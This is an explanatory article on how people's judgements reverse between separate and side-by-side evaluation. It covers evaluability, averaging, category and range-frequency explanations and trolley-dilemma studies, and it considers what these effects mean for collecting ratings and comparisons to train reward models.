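# Human Judgements of Decision Scenarios Rated Separately or Compared

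## Separate and comparative judgements, and the data built from them

People often rank the same two decisions differently depending on whether they judge each one alone or see both together. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed the early experiments on this in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, covering salaries, job applicants, second-hand books, election candidates and environmental causes. The effect now has practical importance for people who build automated systems. Researchers ask members of the public to judge hypothetical decisions to help design rules for allocating kidneys or donated food (Flanigan and Si, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, 2026), and developers train language models on people's scores and comparisons of the models' answers. In each case, someone chooses what raters see and how they respond,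 and both choices can affect the responses.

Suppose a hospital is choosing settings for a system that schedules operations. Option J cuts waiting by 40 days but breaks one promise to a patient, such as a confirmed operation date. Option S cuts waiting by 10 days and breaks no promises.

A rater who sees only J has to score it from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). Forty days sounds like an improvement, but she doesn't know how long patients wait now or what other settings could achieve. She needs no such background to see that the broken promise is bad, and she gives J a 3. If she sees only S, she has the same trouble judging its 10 days but finds nothing else wrong with it, and gives it a 5. If she sees both options together, she can tell that S achieves a quarter of what J does, and she may well decide that 30 extra days are worth one broken promise and choose J. The scores are invented,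 but a careful rater could answer this way. The waiting figure is hard to call good or bad without a comparison (psychologists say it has low evaluability), and the second option supplies one.

Hsee and colleagues report a 1993 study of invented congressional races in which one candidate would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, while the other would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. Participants who saw both voted for the first, but when they evaluated the candidates separately, they rated the second higher.

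### What the rater sees, and how the rater answers

In separate evaluation, a person judges one option with no alternative in view, while in joint evaluation they judge two or more options in view together. A joint–separate reversal occurs when one option ranks higher in separate evaluation and the other ranks higher in joint evaluation. Following Hsee and colleagues, J is the option favoured by joint evaluation and S is the option favoured by separate evaluation.

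Many real judgements fall between separate and comparative evaluation. Someone looking for a house may see one property at a time but still compare each with the ones she remembers. Hsee and colleagues therefore treat the distinction as a continuum, and call evaluation purely separate only in designs where each person sees a single option. A person who rates several options in turn can remember the earlier ones and compare them with the later ones.

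Most paid rating work falls somewhere between separate and joint evaluation. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 specialists in Chinese painting each score 50 paintings from 1 to 5. The screen showed one painting at a time, but the specialists could open a side panel of reference paintings for each score level, and they could remember the paintings they had already seen. After a two-day rest, the same specialists compared the paintings in pairs, and the researchers say they cannot fully rule out an effect of familiarity. Scores collected this way are probably closer to joint evaluation than scores from people who each saw only one item. A small gap between a rating project's scores and its comparisons is therefore weak evidence that presentation hardly matters.

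The evaluation mode is what the rater has in view, and the response scale is the form of the answer, such as a score from 1 to 7, a price, or a choice between two options. Experimenters have often changed both at once, as in the first demonstration of a joint–separate reversal, published in 1992. Participants considered ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour, including $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour, or $500 for each. Of the participants who saw these two together and chose the more acceptable one, 75% picked the unequal split, which gave them more money. Of those who saw the settlements one at a time and rated them, 71% rated the equal split higher. Because the two groups differed in both what they saw and how they answered, these percentages don't show which difference mattered.

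A later experiment, which Hsee and colleagues also describe, kept the response scale fixed by asking every student to name a salary for a programmer they imagined hiring. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one more, $33,200 against $31,200 on average. Students who saw only one offered an average of $26,800 to the experienced candidate and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Since the response scale was the same, seeing one candidate instead of both must have caused the reversal.

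The response scale alone can also produce a reversal. In a 1997 experiment with consumer goods, all participants saw the products side by side. Those asked to choose one tended to pick cheaper brands, such as a $139 microwave oven, while those asked to rate how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 oven.

Suppose the hospital collects separate scores for J and S, then asks for a choice, and finds that S scores higher but J is chosen. To find out whether the evaluation mode or the response scale is responsible, it can also show both options on one page and ask for a score from 1 to 7 for each. If the evaluation mode is responsible, J should now score higher. If the response scale is responsible, S should keep its lead. Comparing these joint scores with the separate scores isolates the effect of seeing both options together, and comparing them with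 the choices isolates the effect of the response scale. Choices alone can't separate the two effects, because nobody can choose between two options after seeing only one.

### Two groups, or one person twice

The students who proposed a salary for a single programmer never saw the other one, so none of them contradicted themselves. If the groups were otherwise alike, the experiment shows that presenting the programmers separately or together affects the average salary, but not how many of the students would have reversed their own ranking, or which ones.

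The gap between groups and individuals can be even wider with scores and choices. Suppose ten raters score both hospital options and then choose between them. Seven give J a 5 and S a 4. The other three care a great deal about promises, and give J a 1 and S a 7. S wins on ratings, with an average of 4.9 to J's 3.8, but J wins on choices, seven to three. The group results show a reversal even though all ten raters chose the option they had scored higher. The reversal comes entirely from the pooling, because an average reflects how far apart each person's two scores are and a vote does not.

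Testing whether an evaluator is consistent requires asking the same evaluator more than once. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had subjects choose between a bet with a high chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later name a price for each bet separately. Subjects who had chosen the bet with the likelier win often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. The salary experiment lacks such reversals within one person. But because Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects chose jointly and priced separately, the evaluation mode and the response scale changed together.

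In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people judge 500 pairs of answers written by a language model. One group of 13 annotators scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and a different group of 13 compared the answers in each pair, with "equal" allowed. The order implied by the scores matched the comparison for 40.6% of pairs. This figure measures agreement between two groups, not individuals' consistency across formats, although Zhao and colleagues cite the work as showing that ratings and rankings disagree even when the same annotators supply both.

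A good part of the headline disagreement between scores and comparisons looks like ties and ordinary differences between people. In 45.0% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2%. Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the comparison format by checking a fourth annotator against the pooled answer of three others. They gave half credit when only one side said "equal", and agreement was 62.7%. The same half credit raises the match between scores and comparisons to about 63% (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because pooled panels should agree with each other more than a single annotator agrees with a panel, so their similarity may hide some real effect of format.

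The same researchers also had annotators score both answers of a pair while seeing them together. Those joint scores implied a different order from the separate scores in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both versions used a 1 to 7 scale, so a switch from scoring to choosing cannot explain the mismatch. Some of the 58% would appear even if the presentation had not changed, and the rate at which two rounds of separate scores disagree would help show how much.

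### Three kinds of consistency

**The same question repeated.** Retest disagreement is the share of questions that a rater answers differently when asked again in the same format. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six pairs twice each in every session. Across the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and changed more often for pairs with more trade-offs. The painting specialists changed their answers at similar rates, matching their earlier answer in 78.3% to 93.3% of repeated comparisons, depending on the specialist. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a much less consistent rater, who had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

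**The same pair in two formats.** Cross-format disagreement is the share of pairs for which a rater's scores and direct comparison imply different orders. The hospital rater who gives S a 5 and J a 3, then chooses J, adds one such pair. Her total will include some retest disagreement, because a person who changes one in six answers when the same question is repeated in the same format will not become more consistent when the format changes.

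**Agreement between raters** is the extent to which different people give the same answer to the same question in the same format. The five specialists assigned to each kind of painting were unanimous on 42.4% of their direct comparisons, but on only 28.7% of the same pairs when Zhao and colleagues derived the order from their scores. Specialists therefore agreed with one another considerably more when comparing, though a specialist's own scores and comparisons could still conflict. Low agreement between raters also doesn't imply that any of them is erratic. One person who always puts promises first and another who always puts waiting times first will disagree about J and S every time.

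A rater can do well on all of these and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so gives stable answers to a different question from the intended one. A hospital rater who thinks the 40 days saved are a total across all patients, rather than a figure for each patient, has the same problem, and a whole panel could share that misunderstanding.

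*On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* argues that joint evaluation can give too much weight to features that barely affect anyone's experience, so it is too simple to treat the side-by-side answer as the considered one and the separate score as the mistake. If nobody minded waiting for most of the days that J saves, the difference between 40 and 10 would look large in a side-by-side comparison but matter little in the clinic.

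Careful people can also answer inconsistently. Flanigan and Si model a person who holds several priorities, each with real authority, and has no settled way of trading them off. If the format forces such a person to pick J or S, the pick may be arbitrary and may differ the next week. An "I can't decide" option would let them report the conflict.

### From answers to a reward model

Developers train a reward model on human or AI judgements so that it can score new outputs. With ratings, the label is the score itself. Bansal and colleagues rescale the 1–7 scores to 0–1 and train the model to reproduce them. With comparisons, the label is only which of the two outputs won, and developers train the model to score the winner above the loser. When several people have judged the same item, developers usually pool their answers first, often by average or majority. They then use the trained reward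 model in place of the raters. A developer can have a language model write many candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score, as Bansal and colleagues do with 64 candidates, or can train the language model further to produce answers that score well.

If 1 becomes 0 and 7 becomes 1, the hospital rater's separate scores turn into labels of about 0.67 for S and 0.33 for J, but her choice turns into a label that puts J above S. A model trained on the scores learns to favour S, while one trained on the choice learns to favour J. If she had called the two options equal, Bansal and colleagues' method would have dropped her comparison before training, because a tie gives the model no winner to learn from. Dropping ties can remove a lot of data. Bansal and colleagues trained on judgements from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 47.1% of its comparisons that they analysed came out as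 "equal".

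## Why a judgement changes when the alternatives are in view

The hospital rater who saw only option J had trouble judging its 40 days. The main explanation of joint–separate reversals, which Hsee and colleagues call the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are easy to judge without a comparison and others are hard. When people see one option alone, they react to a hard attribute in much the same way whatever its value, so the easy attribute largely decides which option scores higher. When they see both options, they can tell which is better on every attribute. The hard attribute then counts for more, while the easy one gains little because people could already judge it. If they care enough about the hard attribute, or the options differ enough on it, the ranking reverses.

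*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) also predicts the direction of the reversal. People who see both options should favour the one that is better on the attribute that is hard to judge on its own, but when each person sees only one option, the one that is better on the easy attribute should be rated higher. A reversal in the other direction would count against the hypothesis.

An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when people fully understand it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who learns that a hotel room costs $50 a night in a country whose prices she doesn't know. She knows what $50 is worth, but not whether it is a good price for a room there. Evaluability therefore depends on the rater as well as the attribute, and a manager who works with the hospital's waiting list every day could probably tell at once whether 40 days is good or bad. Attributes with only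 two possible values, such as whether the hospital keeps a promise, are easy for almost everyone to evaluate, because a rater who sees one value knows whether it is the better or the worse of the two.

### What a rater has to know

Hsee and colleagues use a curve to show how good or bad a rater judges each value to be, and its shape depends on what the rater knows. A rater who knows only that higher is better can't tell whether a particular value is good or bad. On average she will rate every value as neutral, so the curve is flat, although individual answers may vary widely.

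If a person knows the average, any value above it looks good and any value below it looks bad, so two values on the same side get similar ratings. For example, two applicants to a business school might score 590 and 610 on the admission test. If the average is 500, both scores look good. If the average is 600, the 610 looks good and the 590 looks bad.

A rater who knows the best and worst possible values can place any value between them, so the curve of ratings against values rises steadily. It rises faster when the range is narrow. Scores of 590 and 610 look further apart if scores run from 550 to 650 than if they run from 400 to 800. Real curves are smoother than these because people guess at whatever they don't know.

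Hsee and colleagues tested the three shapes on 294 college students, who rated an applicant's potential from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant, Jane, had taken an unfamiliar exam in another country. Each student saw one of four scores and one of three descriptions of the exam, so nobody rated more than one version of Jane. The mean ratings were:

| What the students knew about the exam | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
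|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The range was 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Among students given no further information, an extra 300 points raised the rating by only 0.71, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the ratings for any two scores. Students who knew the average rated 1,300 much higher than 1,200 but hardly distinguished scores on the same side of that gap. Among those who knew the range, the same 300 points raised the rating by 5.26, and the ratings for all the scores differed reliably from one another. None of these students saw a second applicant, so a sentence of background can make a number meaningful, much as a comparison can. The task favoured the hypothesis, though, because the students knew almost nothing about Jane except her exam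 score. It also involved no trade-off, so it could not produce a reversal.

### Switching a reversal on and off

The programmer study did involve a trade-off, between grades and programming experience. Some of its 112 students judged a single candidate, and the others judged both. Hsee asked those who had seen one candidate how clear an idea they had of each attribute, from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). Their ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience, so experience was the harder attribute to evaluate. As Hsee had predicted, it had more influence when students saw both candidates.

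Hsee tested for a reversal by comparing the salary gap between the candidates when students rated them separately with the gap when students saw both. The change was far too large to put down to chance. But the experienced programmer's $2,000 lead among students who saw both was less certain (p = 0.1, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if there were no real difference). The study is therefore strong evidence that grades mattered more in separate evaluation, but weaker evidence that students who saw both candidates preferred the experienced one.

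If reversals occur because one attribute is harder to evaluate than another, making that attribute easier to evaluate should remove them. Hsee tested this with two CD changers. Changer J had 0.003% distortion and held 5 discs, while changer S had 0.01% distortion and held 20. All 202 students learned that lower distortion means better sound, and some also learned that distortion in most models ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. Some students judged the changers separately and others compared them, and all named the most they would pay.

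| What the students knew about distortion | What they saw | Changer J | Changer S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that lower is better | Both changers | $228 | $204 |
| Only that lower is better | One changer | $212 | $256 |
| The usual range | Both changers | $222 | $186 |
| The usual range | One changer | $222 | $177 |

When students weren't told the range of distortion on the market, those who saw one changer offered more for S and those who saw both offered more for J. When they were told the range, both groups offered more for J. Nearly all the change in separate evaluation came from S, for which students offered $79 less once they could see that its distortion was close to the worst on the market. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the programmer study, because Hsee changed the information about one attribute and kept the products the same.

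An attribute that is hard to evaluate isn't enough by itself to cause a reversal. Hsee asked 98 students to price one or both of two televisions. One had a clarity score of 90 and a warranty score of 9, and the other had scores of 40 and 18. Each student answered in the same evaluation mode before and after learning that the warranty score was a number of months. When both scores were bare numbers, students offered more for the clearer set in both modes. Once they knew what the warranty score meant, those who saw a single set offered more for the longer warranty, which produced a reversal between modes. This separate preference was fairly weak (p = 0.12), but the change between modes was reliable.

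The hypothesis also predicts that range information will have little effect when a reversal comes from the response scale. The reversal in the 1997 microwave experiment was of this kind, and telling participants that microwaves cost between $99 and $299 did not reduce it. The comparison with distortion is imperfect because most shoppers already know roughly what a microwave costs, while few know what counts as low distortion.

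### The hospital example in numbers

A small formula shows how a rater can reverse her ranking without changing her priorities. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

score = w·k·x + (1 − w)·y

Here x is how well an option does on waiting and y is how well it does on promises, both from 0 to 1. The weight w is the share of the rater's concern that goes to waiting. The factor k, also from 0 to 1, is how much of the waiting figure she can use. In this example, J has an x of 0.8 and a y of 0.3, and S has an x of 0.2 and a y of 0.9. The weight w is 0.7, so the rater cares more about waiting than about promises.

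With both options in view, she can use the waiting figures fully, so k is 1. J scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and S scores 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. If she sees only one option and k drops to 0.2, J scores 0.112 + 0.09 = 0.202 and S scores 0.028 + 0.27 = 0.298. S now scores higher than J, although w hasn't changed.

The options differ by 0.6 on each attribute, so J leads whenever w·k is larger than 1 − w. For this rater that means any k above about 0.43. Telling her the range of waiting times that other settings achieve might be enough to get her there without showing her a second option. A rater with a w of 0.4 would favour S even at a k of 1, so she would give no reversal in either mode, however little she knew about waiting lists. (The formula only compares options. A small k drags both scores down, whereas a real rater who can't place a figure would tend to treat it as neutral.)

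### Money and fairness

The evaluability hypothesis has more rival explanations in the study of neighbours settling a dispute. Participants in separate evaluation rated several settlements one after another, and Hsee and colleagues don't specify whether the people who chose between settlements had also rated them. The majority who chose the unequal split ($600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour) may or may not be largely the same people as the majority who rated the equal split ($500 each) higher. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, who ran the study, concluded in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions* (1992) that people care a great deal about relative payoffs when they judge a single outcome, and more about their own payoff when they choose among several.

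Hsee and colleagues explain this by treating the payoff as the attribute that is hard to evaluate. Without a comparison, it is difficult to say whether $500 is a good settlement, but it is easy to see whether two people got the same amount.

Bazerman and two other researchers later proposed a different reason. They suggested that people want equality but think they should consider money. People are freer to follow the "want" when they see a single option, because seeing two makes the "should" harder to ignore. Hsee and colleagues find this plausible for money and fairness but object that it doesn't generalize well. It is hard to say in advance whether grades or programming experience is the "want", and the proposal doesn't explain why distortion ranges would matter.

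A study of MBA students is harder to explain by evaluability. Students judging job offers showed the same kind of reversal between a higher salary and fair treatment, although they presumably knew what graduates like them could earn. Hsee and colleagues reply that even an informed student learns more about a salary from a second offer. That may be right, but if any extra information counts as making a salary easier to evaluate, the hypothesis is hard to refute unless researchers measure evaluability separately, as Hsee did with the programmers.

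The reversal might also come from the order in which people do the arithmetic. Hsee describes a model in which people who see one option value each of its attributes, while people who see two first work out the difference on each attribute and then value that difference. The order matters because each extra dollar usually adds less value than the one before. If the value of money is its square root, $600 is worth 24.5 and $500 is worth 22.4, so the larger payoff is only 2.1 better when a person judges the options separately. When she compares them, she values the $100 difference directly and gets 10. The neighbour's extra $200 subtracts 14.1 from the value of the unequal settlement in either mode, because the other settlement has no inequality. If she gives her own money double weight, its advantage is 4.3 when she judges separately, which is too little to outweigh the inequality, and 20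 when she compares, which is enough.

Those figures are invented, but they show that a reversal between money and fairness can occur without any uncertainty about what $500 is worth. The model fits the CD changer results less well, because nothing in it explains why a sentence about the usual range would eliminate the reversal.

### When less looks better

In these experiments each option was better in some respect, so a person could reasonably prefer either. Hsee (1998) removed this trade-off in *Less Is Better*. He asked 69 students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup and the other put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving offered $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7. Students who saw both offered $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7. Few people know what 7 or 8 ounces of ice cream is worth, but anyone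 can see whether a cup is overflowing or not full.

Hsee acknowledges that nobody in the experiment knowingly preferred less ice cream. He expects people in the ice cream trade to be less likely to show the effect, because they can judge 8 ounces without looking at the cup.

The cup acts as a reference point, and a decision scenario can easily contain one too, such as a target. If one hospital option cuts waiting by 25 days against a target of 30, and another cuts it by 20 days against a target of 15, people who rate the options separately may rate the second option higher because it beats its target.

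Hsee found the same pattern with dinnerware. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 plus eight cups and eight saucers. Two of the cups and seven of the saucers were broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. The 104 students offered $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger one when they saw one set each, but $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger when they saw both. Most of the change was in the offers for the larger set, which the broken pieces had made look worse than it was when students saw it alone.

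### Averaging alone, adding side by side

Another possible explanation for the dinnerware prices is that people who see one set judge the average quality of its pieces, which the broken saucers lower, while people who see both sets add up what each contains. Weaver and Garcia (2018), in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, propose as a general rule that people average in separate evaluation and add in joint evaluation.

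One CV might list two publications in leading journals, worth 9 points each, and another the same two plus two papers in middling journals, worth 5 each. The shorter CV has the higher average, 9 against 7, but the longer one has the higher total, 28 against 18. Weaver and Garcia found both patterns among law professors judging candidates for academic posts. Adding middle-tier publications to a higher-tier one lowered a candidate's evaluation when the professors saw that candidate alone, but raised it when they saw two candidates side by side. In another of their studies, each further piece of mildly favourable information lowered evaluations a little more when candidates were judged separately and raised them a little more when they were judged jointly.

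Law professors know how good a law journal is, and the evaluability hypothesis suggests that reversals should be weaker among people who know the field. This result is therefore somewhat hard to explain by evaluability, though averaging explains it without difficulty. Evaluability may still play a part, since even a professor may find a journal's standing easier to judge than how many papers a candidate ought to have. Weaver and Garcia attributed the effect to a shift in the reference points people use in each mode, which makes the two explanations more similar. But averaging can't replace evaluability, because the CD changers differed in their values, not in how many good features each had, and the study changed only the information about distortion.

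Averaging can mislead people who write decision scenarios. Across seven studies, *The Presenter's Paradox* (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz) found that people preparing a presentation tend to include every favourable detail and don't foresee that the minor ones will dilute the major ones. Mentioning slightly shorter telephone queues in the hospital's description of J may lower J's score when it is rated separately but raise its chance of winning a direct comparison.

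The same could happen with harms. The averaging/summation model in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events* implies that a mild bad event can soften the reaction to a severe one, if people respond to the average. Harms with severities of 8 and 2 total 10, but their average is 5, which is lower than the 8 of the severe harm alone. Someone rating scenarios separately might then give a better score to one with a broken promise and a late letter than to one with only the broken promise.

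### Judging within a category

Reversals also occur between options that share no attributes. Hsee and colleagues describe a study of two problems, multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs. People who saw both problems together thought the disease was more important, but those who saw them one at a time gave more importance to the fishing.

A shortage of information can't fully explain this. If people had no idea how important either problem was, they should have rated the two similarly, but they rated the fishing higher. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) explain in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that people who judge a case alone compare it with other cases of the same kind that come to mind. Most people will say that an eagle is large and a cabin is small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings.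 Likewise, cyanide fishing is a serious problem among environmental problems, whereas multiple myeloma seems a minor one among threats to human health. When people see both problems, they also compare the categories, and most rank human health higher.

If this explanation is right, people should rank severe burns above a sprained ankle in both modes, because they judge both injuries against the same set of comparisons whether they see them together or apart. The order of an injury and a fraud may change between modes, because people who see them separately judge each against a different set.

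Sunstein and colleagues tested the second half of this on 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each person judged a legal case alone, such as one in which a child needed hospital treatment after a safety cap failed. They then saw a case from another category, such as a company that had sold repainted cars as new, compared the two, and judged the new case on the same scale. The researchers did the same with public causes, pairing threats to human health with threats to the environment. Nobody rated the same case twice, so the evidence for a shift comes from comparing different people's ratings of each case. The researchers report reversals in both the legal cases and the public causes. Because each participant's first rating stood while they gave the second, some of the shift may come from wanting the two ratings to fit the comparison they had just made.

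Hsee and colleagues accept the category explanation and treat it as complementary to their own, with the category supplying information that a rater would otherwise lack. The two explanations do have different practical implications. A hospital that worries about unfamiliar figures can print the usual range of waiting times beside them. But that won't help it compare scores for a scheduling decision with scores for a refused cancer drug, because raters will have judged each against different things. Moral dilemmas can have the same problem, since they often set unlike harms against each other.

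### When the other items set the scale

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum demonstrated the problem in 1999 using only numbers. One group of people rated how large the number 9 is and another group rated 221, and the average rating for 9 was significantly higher. He argued that 9 brings to mind small numbers, among which it is large, while 221 brings to mind three-digit numbers, among which it is small. None of these people thought 9 was larger than 221, just as none of the students who saw a single programmer had ranked the two candidates.

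A rater who works through a batch of scenarios has less need to imagine comparisons, because the other scenarios provide them. According to Allen Parducci's 1965 range-frequency theory, a rating depends partly on where an item falls between the lowest and highest items in the set (its range position) and partly on how many items in the set lie below it (its frequency position).

Suppose five scenarios have severities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90. The scenario at 40 is 30 points above the lowest in a range of 80, so its range position is 30/80 = 0.375. Three of the other four scenarios are milder, so its frequency position is 3/4 = 0.75. With equal weights, the average of the two positions is 0.5625, or about 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

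If the same scenario, at 40, appears in a set of 10, 40, 60, 80 and 90, its range position is still 0.375, but its frequency position falls to 0.25 because only one of the other four scenarios is milder. The average is now 0.3125, or about 2.9 on the scale. Here the scenario at 60 gets 4.4, the same rating the scenario at 40 got in the first set.

The evaluability hypothesis doesn't predict this drop. Both sets run from 10 to 90, so a rater who relied on the range alone would score the scenario at about 3.3 in either. But range-frequency theory can't explain a reversal in the order of two severities within one set, because the more severe scenario is always higher in both range and rank. It predicts differences in scores across sets. If the hospital gives one rater mostly mild scenarios and another mostly severe ones, it should expect them to score a shared scenario differently even when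 they agree completely about how bad it is.

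## How people judge moral scenarios alone and side by side

Moral dilemmas often pit a number, such as how many lives an act saves, against a feature that people can judge without a comparison, such as whether the act involves killing someone by hand. If evaluability affects moral judgements as it does judgements of CD changers, people should give the number more weight when they see two dilemmas together.

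Most of the research uses versions of two cases that philosophers invented. In the trolley case, a runaway train is about to kill several people, and a bystander can flip a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the train is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Both acts kill one person to save several, but most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the man.

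The intention principle, which philosophers also call the doctrine of double effect, supports both of these answers. It forbids harming someone as a means to an end but can allow harm that is only a foreseen side effect. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the train, while the person on the side track plays no part in saving anyone. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total benefit, would act in both cases, and someone who thinks it is always wrong to actively cause harm would act in neither.

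### Two emergencies at once

Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2018), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, tested what people do when they face both problems together. They changed the footbridge case so that the bystander flips a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him, which keeps the two cases from also differing in physical contact. Dropping the man saves five workmen, while diverting the train in the other case saves three.

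Three hundred people recruited online took part in the first experiment. One group read only the drop case, another read only the divert case, and a third read that both emergencies were happening at once and that they had time to flip one switch or neither. A second experiment repeated this with 201 people who said what they would do and 309 who said what they should do.

| Sample | Drop, seen alone | Divert, seen alone | Both seen: drop | Both seen: divert | Both seen: neither |
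|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people, "would" | 41% | 75% | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 201 people, "would" | 41% | 88% | 43% | 23% | 34% |
| 309 people, "should" | 38% | 73% | 46% | 19% | 36% |

Much of the fall from 75% to 18% for diverting comes from how the question is asked. A person who approves of both acts must give one up when she can flip only one switch, and she will give up diverting if she wants to save the most lives.

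The separate answers give a fairer baseline. If 75% of people would divert the train and 41% would drop the man, at least 34% would divert but not drop. If seeing both cases changed nothing, at least that share of the third group should have chosen to divert, but only 18% did. The expected minimum was 46% in the second sample and 35% in the third, but only 23% and 19% chose to divert. Seeing both cases therefore seems to have led about half of the people who would have treated them differently to treat them alike. Many of them apparently switched to doing nothing. In the first sample, at most 25% would have done nothing in both cases when judging each alone, but 37% did nothing when they saw both.

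Barak-Corren and colleagues conclude that people who see both cases may split into two groups, those who would act in both and those who would act in neither. The researchers had to infer the first group because no participant could flip both switches. Someone who drops a man to save five people is probably also willing to divert a train, but the researchers didn't ask participants whether they would do both.

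The people who chose to do nothing may have been less committed to that choice than it seems. In the second experiment, Barak-Corren and colleagues asked people who had seen both cases to suppose that their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 who had chosen to do nothing, 37 now chose to drop the man and 20 to divert the train. If they had done nothing because they generally objected to using people as a means, more of them should have diverted the train. The researchers suggest that some chose inaction because it was an easy way to avoid a hard decision.

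A third experiment, with 330 people, left out the option of doing nothing. People who saw one case rated how moral it would be to act from 1 to 10, averaging 6.04 for diverting and 5.00 for dropping. People who saw both cases rated which act was more moral on a scale from −5 to 5, and leaned towards dropping by an average of 0.45 points (p = 0.035). This lean was small, and either the change in evaluation mode or the change in response scale could have contributed to it.

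### More consistent people who agree less

Suppose ten people judge the cases separately, and all ten would divert the train but refuse to drop the man. They then compare the cases and decide that the difference between the two doesn't matter. Five conclude that they should act in both cases, and five that they should act in neither. Each person now treats the cases alike, but 25 of the 45 possible pairs of people disagree about each case, whereas none did before.

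This can happen because people who notice a conflict between two of their answers can resolve it by changing either one. Those who are surer about saving lives will change their answer about the man, while those who are surer about not killing will change their answer about the train. This difference doesn't show when people see the divert case alone, since a utilitarian and a follower of the intention principle both approve of diverting the train.

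Division increases much less in the real data than in this example. If everyone in the first sample who chose to drop the man would also have diverted the train, 63% of people who saw both cases approved of diverting, compared with 75% of those who saw it alone. Two people chosen at random would then disagree about diverting 47% of the time if they had seen both cases, and 37% if they had seen only that one. For dropping the man, disagreement rises only from 48% to 49%, because people who saw that case alone were already almost evenly divided.

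Barak-Corren and colleagues think such a split could be useful when the aim is to find out where people disagree, but a problem when they have to reach an agreement. A hospital that collects separate scores could face a milder version of this problem. Its raters might accept the same schedule for different reasons and discover their disagreement only when they see a second schedule.

### Whose ratings move

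Which way people resolve a conflict may depend on principles they already hold. Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, most of them Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, stealing, torture and three other acts. They could say that each act was never permissible, permissible if it did more good than harm, or obligatory if it did more good than harm.

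Lombrozo labelled the 196 people with scores at or above the median "consequentialist" (judging acts by their results) and the other 140 "deontological" (judging acts by rules or duties). These labels are relative. Most people gave mixed answers, and someone could count as consequentialist while saying that three of the six acts are never permissible.

The participants also rated how permissible it was to act in the trolley and footbridge cases, from 1 (definitely not) to 6 (definitely). A third of them saw only the trolley case, a third saw only the footbridge case, and the rest read both before rating either. People who saw only one case gave an average of 4.42 for flipping the switch and 2.39 for pushing the man, a gap of 2.03. Those who read both gave averages of 4.20 and 2.63, a smaller gap of 1.57.

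This change came from the consequentialists, whose two ratings moved closer together when they saw both cases. Deontological participants gave each case much the same rating whether they saw it alone or with the other. Lombrozo argues that if comparing the cases simply made people more reflective or less emotional, everyone should have moved towards the consequentialist answer. She concludes that people's principles partly shape their judgements.

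The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The difference between the two groups was small (r = 0.13), and the consequentialists' ratings changed only partly in line with their principles. When they saw both cases, they rated pushing the man as more permissible but flipping the switch as less permissible, even though flipping it still saved four more lives than doing nothing.

The order of the cases mattered too. Among people who read both, those who read the trolley case first rated flipping the switch 4.59 on average, no lower than the 4.42 from people who saw that case alone. Those who read the footbridge case first rated it 3.80. The lower average among people who read both therefore came entirely from those who read the trolley case second. Everyone in this group had read both cases before answering, so the order shouldn't have mattered if they had simply noticed that the cases were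 alike. Those who read the footbridge case first may instead have carried their disapproval of pushing over to flipping the switch. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects of this kind as well established in research on moral decisions.

### Killing directly to save many

The train cases involve similar numbers of lives, and the difference between five and one is easy to see. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) used options that differ more. In one, a person kills someone directly to save many people, while in the other, a person kills someone indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, and saves only a few. The six studies had 719 participants in total.

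| Studies | What the researchers varied | Who gave the answers being compared | Direct killing to save many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a and 1b | Separate or joint evaluation | Different groups | Worse when separate, better when joint |
| 2 | Separate or joint evaluation | The same people | Worse when separate, better when joint |
| 3 | Choice or matching | Different groups | Judged better more often in matching |
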